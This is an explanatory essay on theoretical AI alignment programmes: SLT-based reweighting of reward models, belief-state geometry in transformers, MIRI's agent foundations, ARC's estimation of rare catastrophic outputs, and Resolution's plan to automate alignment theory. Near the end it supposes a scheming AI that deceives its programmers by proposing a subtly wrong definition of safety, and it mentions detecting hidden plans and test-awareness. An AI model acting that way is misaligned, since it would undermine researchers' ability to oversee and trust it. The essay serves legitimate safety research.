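The closest competitor to patterning is SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to find the parts of a reward model's activity that respond to formatting and suppresses them when the model runs. Its best gain on the hard split was 10.3 points in its standard version and 13.2 in a version that drew on RM-Bench, as patterning did. Patterning gained 14.2 points, but on different reward models, so I would call the two methods about level. SteerRM needs no training, whereas patterning took about 2,000 hours of computation on advanced AI chips, plus retraining.

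Patterning weights can be reused, which saves some computation. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model worked about as well on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. On a Llama model they raised hard-split accuracy by only 2.8 points, while SteerRM raised it by 9.2 points on a reward model built from the same Llama model. Better data can improve accuracy far more than either method. A Llama-based reward model of similar size, trained on a curated set of 40 million preference pairs, scores 93.5% on the hard split.

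### Whether the result needed SLT

Patterning seems to do more than give less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. When Wang and colleagues reweighted by length alone, the result overshot badly, with 72.0% on the hard split and 46.3% on the easy split. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same run. But they tested length-only reweighting in a single run at one strength, and they acknowledge that a tuned version might do better.

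Influence functions are a more serious alternative. Statisticians developed them decades ago to estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. The usual version approximates the loss around the trained weights as a simple bowl, which fits badly when the loss is flat in some directions. Susceptibilities avoid this approximation by sampling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their susceptibilities are closely related to a Bayesian form of influence function, and that patterning can be seen as choosing data by influence. Other researchers have used ordinary influence functions to prune preference data and to choose edits to training documents that change how a retrained model behaves.

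Wang and colleagues did not run ordinary influence functions on the same task, so nobody knows whether those would have done as well. The covariance formula comes from general Bayesian statistics. SLT's narrower contribution is a proof that the sampling estimate becomes accurate in a certain limit, even for singular models. The LLC and the free energy formula play no direct part in the reward-model result, because the measured properties were ordinary losses. The reweighting was also too strong to satisfy the theory's assumption of small changes, and the team describe its success at that strength as an empirical finding.

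The experiment shows that researchers guided by SLT can build a working tool, but it is much weaker evidence that SLT correctly describes how large networks learn.

### An outside test on a larger language model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested SLT's measurements more directly in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, learned to close brackets. They first identified the circuit responsible without using SLT, by switching off or altering parts of the model and seeing how its predictions changed. They then checked whether the parts with the largest causal effects also had the most tightly constrained weights.

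The study divided the model into 144 components and followed them through 154 saved stages of training. Its main geometric measure was how sharply the model's predictions change, on average, when a component's weights move slightly. Changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's causal effect. Replacing each component's own effect with the median effect across the model barely lowered the correlation, to 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore reflected a trend shared by the whole network, and the measure was a poor guide to which component was responsible.

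This measure is ordinary curvature, which does not depend on SLT. The team also computed an estimate closer to the LLC, which counts the directions in which a component's weights are constrained. This estimate was more specific to each component, but its correlation with the growth of components in the bracket circuit was only 0.09. The count also kept rising as the measurement became more sensitive, because the directions ranged from steep to almost flat with no clear gap. Vaintrob had used a simple matrix example to warn about this situation, which occurred here in a real language model.

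Ji and colleagues also found that sampling strayed too far from the trained network. It is supposed to explore nearby weights, but with standard settings SGLD moved the weights by about three times their typical size, even at the smaller of two step sizes. No run ended in the region where the model still made nearly the same predictions. Nearly all the LLC estimates at that step size were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to keep the samples close left the loss with almost no influence on them. The reward-model experiment used a pull 500 times as strong as the standard one, so it may not have had the same problem. But Wang and colleagues say that theory gives them little control over the accuracy of their sampling.

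Ji and colleagues used more careful sampling to compare components at the end of training. The components' rankings by LLC estimate and by causal effect had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. When they measured distances between weights on a different scale, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The relationship is real, but its strength depends heavily on the text and on the choice of scale, which the theory does not specify.

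### Computational mechanics and belief states

Computational mechanics is a rival theory of how data shape a network's internals. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and Simplex, a research organisation where Adam Shai and Paul Riechers work, applies it to neural networks. SLT mostly studies the shape of the loss around a network's weights, whereas computational mechanics predicts the pattern of activity inside the network as it processes input.

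The theory treats the data as the output of a process with hidden states. For example, a process might emit 0, then 1, then either digit at random, and repeat. Its three hidden states are the three positions in this cycle. A reader who starts with no information gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 0, it was either the fixed 0 or a random digit, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely. The reader now gives a probability of 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second digit is also 0, the reader is certain that a 1 will follow.

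Each set of probabilities is a belief state. With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The point moves as the reader sees more symbols. The theory predicts that a network trained only to guess the next symbol will develop an internal copy of the arrangement of these points.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested the prediction on a three-state process called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on Mess3's output. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in the network's 64-dimensional internal activity that matched the belief states, and they found the predicted fractal there.

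The team checked that the fractal was not an artifact of the method. It appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

In a second process, many different belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions further ahead. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). A network can therefore represent distinctions that do not show in its next output, which matters to anyone trying to detect a hidden plan.

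This is a more striking success than most of SLT's, because the theory predicted a complicated shape and the experiment found it. But Shai and colleagues chose the hidden process themselves. As *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) explains, the predicted shape comes from how beliefs about that process change, which is usually more complicated than the process itself. Nobody knows the hidden process behind human language, so researchers can't calculate the full shape to look for in a commercial model.

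Researchers have only recently begun looking for belief states in real language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a project that Shai and Riechers supported, searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features arranged in triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Features that each cover a different kind of context can form the same shape without representing a mixture of beliefs, so the study checked whether a position within the shape predicted the model's output better than the best single feature, and whether changing the position changed the output. Only one group passed both tests.

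Two later papers also look for belief states in large language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a known variable in ordinary-looking text, so researchers know what to look for. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that models form these patterns in response to the text in their context. Even if both are right, researchers would still need to find beliefs relevant to safety, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Riechers called the theory a foundation for asking better questions and not the answer to all of interpretability or AI safety.

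### The missing test of misaligned behaviour

None of these experiments used a theory to predict misaligned behaviour in a frontier model (one of the most advanced models of its time). The largest network tested was Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024. Wang and Murfet call the alignment applications of patterning "prospective".

The experiments also depended on the researchers knowing what to look for. Wang and Murfet knew both bracket rules, the reward-model team knew about the bias towards long answers, and Shai and colleagues knew the hidden process. A stronger test would be to predict, from a frontier model's training data, a form of misbehaviour that its developers' tests had missed. Lindsey's team came closer to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but used no theory of learning.

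## What the record of theory programmes says about timing

Theory programmes in AI alignment have tended to progress more slowly than their founders hoped, and one of the oldest has concluded that the field will very probably not finish in time. Newer programmes that study neural networks have made faster progress since 2025, but their results fall well short of what a lab would need. Their leaders now hope AI will do much of the remaining work.

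### MIRI and idealised agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, turned to foundational research in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that tests alone could not justify trust in a system more intelligent than people, and that its designers would need a formal understanding of why it should behave well.

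MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but programmers who know about it can say what a practical chess program is meant to approximate.

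One of its problems was how a real AI system, which is part of the world it reasons about, should learn. Ray Solomonoff had defined an ideal predictor in 1964 that considers every environment a computer could simulate and favours the simpler ones, but this predictor is not part of the environment it observes. Nobody had a formal account of learning for a system that is. Soares and Fallenstein assumed there was time to find one, since they thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away.

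In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new research that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, its executive director, reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had lost hope partly because progress was too slow for a field with a deadline. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Outsiders cannot determine the cause either, because MIRI kept most of the research private.

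In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it considered alignment research "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the median forecast in a poll of most of its researchers was that AGI was nine years away. Later in 2024 its agent foundations team left. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

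A reader of MIRI's January statement objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar backgrounds. Such a small number of attempts is weak evidence that the problem is too hard.

MIRI's record is also weak evidence about deep learning theory. MIRI studied idealised agents, and the 2017 work that Soares was most excited about sought foundations for AI that avoided gradient descent altogether. Its researchers had no existing system to test their definitions on, whereas SLT researchers can quickly test a prediction by training a network.

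However, two parts of the experience could easily recur. Capable theorists, with a budget of more than $7 million in 2020, worked for years before they could tell that they were not on course. Meanwhile, the deadline moved closer, from decades away in 2014 to about nine years away in 2023.

### ARC's estimates from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic arguments, which are estimates of a neural network's behaviour that researchers derive from its weights without running it on sample inputs. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be wrong, and researchers can improve it when they notice structure it left out.

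ARC wants such estimates mainly because tests usually miss rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds independently for one input in a million, so the chance of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to measure it. A researcher who knew this structure could measure each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three probabilities.

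The simplest case of estimating average output from weights is a single neuron that outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.06.

For a larger network, ARC describes the values entering the first layer by their cumulants. These are the mean, the variance and further numbers that measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm uses them to approximate the cumulants of the values leaving that layer, then repeats the step for each layer until it reaches the output.

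Since 2025 ARC has organised its research around the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every type of network has an estimator of its average output at least as good as random sampling. Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. ARC's estimator should do no worse in about the same computing time, given the weights and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be as long as the network and doesn't have to be readable by humans.

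ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some networks have no structure to exploit. It expects a method that achieves this to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure. To be useful, the method would also have to find the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC hopes to build it up during training, using about as much computation as the training does.

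In 2025 ARC had algorithms that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the volume shared by many randomly chosen half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary). In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extended this work to neural networks with random weights. The main test used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. The best algorithms beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In theory, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width if the number of layers is fixed.

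The results for rare outputs matter more for safety. Running a network N times reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. With similar computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in N, with an error below 30%.

These networks were untrained, though. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a random network the values stay close to a bell curve, so the algorithm can track only the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the algorithm would miss them. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, to be much harder. ARC published the basic algorithm in 2022, so it took about four years to beat sampling on untrained networks.

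In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which he thinks is less likely than not. He still considers the work worthwhile because he gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before such AI arrives. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is much less time than MIRI took.

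One early milestone is AlgZoo, a set of tiny trained networks, including one with only 432 weights. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, ARC told a reader that, by its own standard of a complete explanation, it "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks".

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a network and use it to correct an estimate. If that continues, he would regard it as "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent very little time on real-world data, which don't follow a bell curve, or on how to decide what behaviour to train for. He expects it will be years before anyone can test methods for deciding this.

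Some outsiders doubt that a complete explanation would be enough. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that the same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what a person wanted and what else was going on, and that analysing the weights cannot reveal those facts. This is a serious objection to using ARC's methods for alignment in general, but a weaker one against the narrower aim of predicting disasters that people would recognise if they investigated. Christiano thinks achieving that aim would already provide most of what is needed.

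### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus started on a much smaller scale. When it announced its work in October 2023, it had a $142,000 grant and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million the following year. Its main project was developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. The founders suspected that important structures form in phase transitions. If researchers could detect these transitions, they might be able to build tools to prevent dangerous capabilities and values from developing.

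At that point Timaeus had contributed to two papers, one on measuring the learning coefficient and the other on phase transitions in a toy model. The strongest objection its founders knew of was that nobody could yet say how common phase transitions were in real training, or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

Within about three years, Timaeus researchers went from working on toy models to reducing a known bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model. ARC has scaled up much more slowly, but it is trying to account for everything a network does, while Timaeus measures selected properties. The sizes of their networks are therefore a poor guide to which is closer to finishing.

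They are also a poor guide to how close Timaeus is to its original aim. The reward-model method does not detect phase transitions or depend on their being common, so the first tool applied to a practical problem came from a different part of the research than the founders had emphasised. It corrected a fault that was already known. A tool that stops dangerous values from forming is still some way off.

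In June 2026, Murfet, Hoogland and other Timaeus researchers joined Irving and members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute to found Resolution, originally called Sequent. It plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It wants to raise $100–150 million at first, then more than ten times that amount if the early work succeeds. The initial target is at least 700 times Timaeus's original grant.

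The founders acknowledge that none of the existing theory non-profits has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They see immense obstacles to changing that in the next two or three years, but think a large organisation might help for two main reasons. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would get only a few rounds of discussion before superintelligence arrives, whereas colleagues in one building can talk every day. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI labs may demand before sharing their most advanced models.

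Resolution's founders expect SLT to help show when and how to intervene in training. They look to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, to determine what behaviour to aim for. They hope to prove that certain training methods would be safe under simplifying assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, but they do not intend to prove guarantees for neural networks. Their approach would produce a partial science that guides training, the middle of the three levels of success.

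The schedule is tight even for that, because Resolution will reach full size around the middle of 2028 if hiring goes to plan, and Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive in 2028 or 2029.

### Whether automation breaks the pattern

Resolution plans to meet the schedule by having AI do much of the research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a computer can check a proof. A model can produce thousands of attempted proofs, a checking program can reject the faulty ones without anyone reading them, and training can reward the model for those that pass.

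AI systems have become extremely good at this kind of work. In 2026 AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution's founders call this a dramatic example of frontier models' progress in mathematics, and say coding agents have improved so rapidly since late 2025 that AI can now run experiments as well. When MIRI gave its verdict in January 2024, no AI system could do anything comparable. A forecast that simply extends the slow pace of earlier programmes would therefore be unreliable.

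But the Erdős conjecture already had a precise statement, and much of alignment theory does not. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the word it uses to distinguish the estimates it wants from those it doesn't. It also wants to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but one of its researchers says nobody has turned that goal into a mathematical conjecture. In SLT, the assumption that gradient descent finds the solutions favoured by the posterior must be stated precisely before anyone can prove it. A theorem-proving AI can't help much until a human or machine has chosen the right definitions, which Resolution's founders suggest may be the hardest part of mathematics.

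Research taste, the judgement to see which questions are worth pursuing, comes from long experience and close mentorship. At the organisation's launch, Resolution's founders wrote that models certainly had less of it than the best human researchers. They plan to rely on the taste of experienced people, much as a university gives a successful professor a larger laboratory to run, and to gather data from which models could learn better judgement. But they admit it is unclear how to deliberately transfer taste from people to models.

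A model that is poor at choosing research problems might still be very useful to a theorist who has already chosen one. But an automated theory programme would need to choose problems well if people stepped back from directing it.

Mistakes of taste are also hard to catch. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe a real network or that the theorem matters for safety. Resolution raises this problem and cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion. Resolution's partial remedy is to test each result by experiment as well as by proof, because a false lead is less likely to pass both. Its founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not scheming against them.

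The difficulty would be greater if the systems were scheming. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this in 2014, when they restricted their agenda to problems they thought people could not safely delegate to machines. An AI with a reason to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design methods for detecting deception. Machine-checked proofs reduce this danger because their validity does not depend on who wrote them, but such an AI could still propose a subtly wrong definition of safety and prove theorems about it correctly.

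Automation also speeds up AI development, so it brings the deadline closer. Suppose that at the present pace theory needed ten more years and superintelligence five. If AI made both kinds of research five times as fast, superintelligence would arrive in one year and the theory in two. To finish first, theory would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI development. It might not, because developers of new capabilities can also check their work quickly and automatically, by training a model and looking at its score.

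Christiano also expects the acceleration to be uneven. He thinks AI will speed up everything to some extent, but its conceptual research may remain "slop", work that looks good in the short term, so that scarce human attention becomes the limit. Even very capable systems might struggle to compress a long chain of discoveries into a few months, and people would need time to understand unfamiliar results before relying on them. He therefore wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as they can now. ARC is nevertheless hiring someone to automate its work as quickly as possible. It has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes from ARC. The contest suits automation because ARC has already defined the problem and a computer can score every entry.
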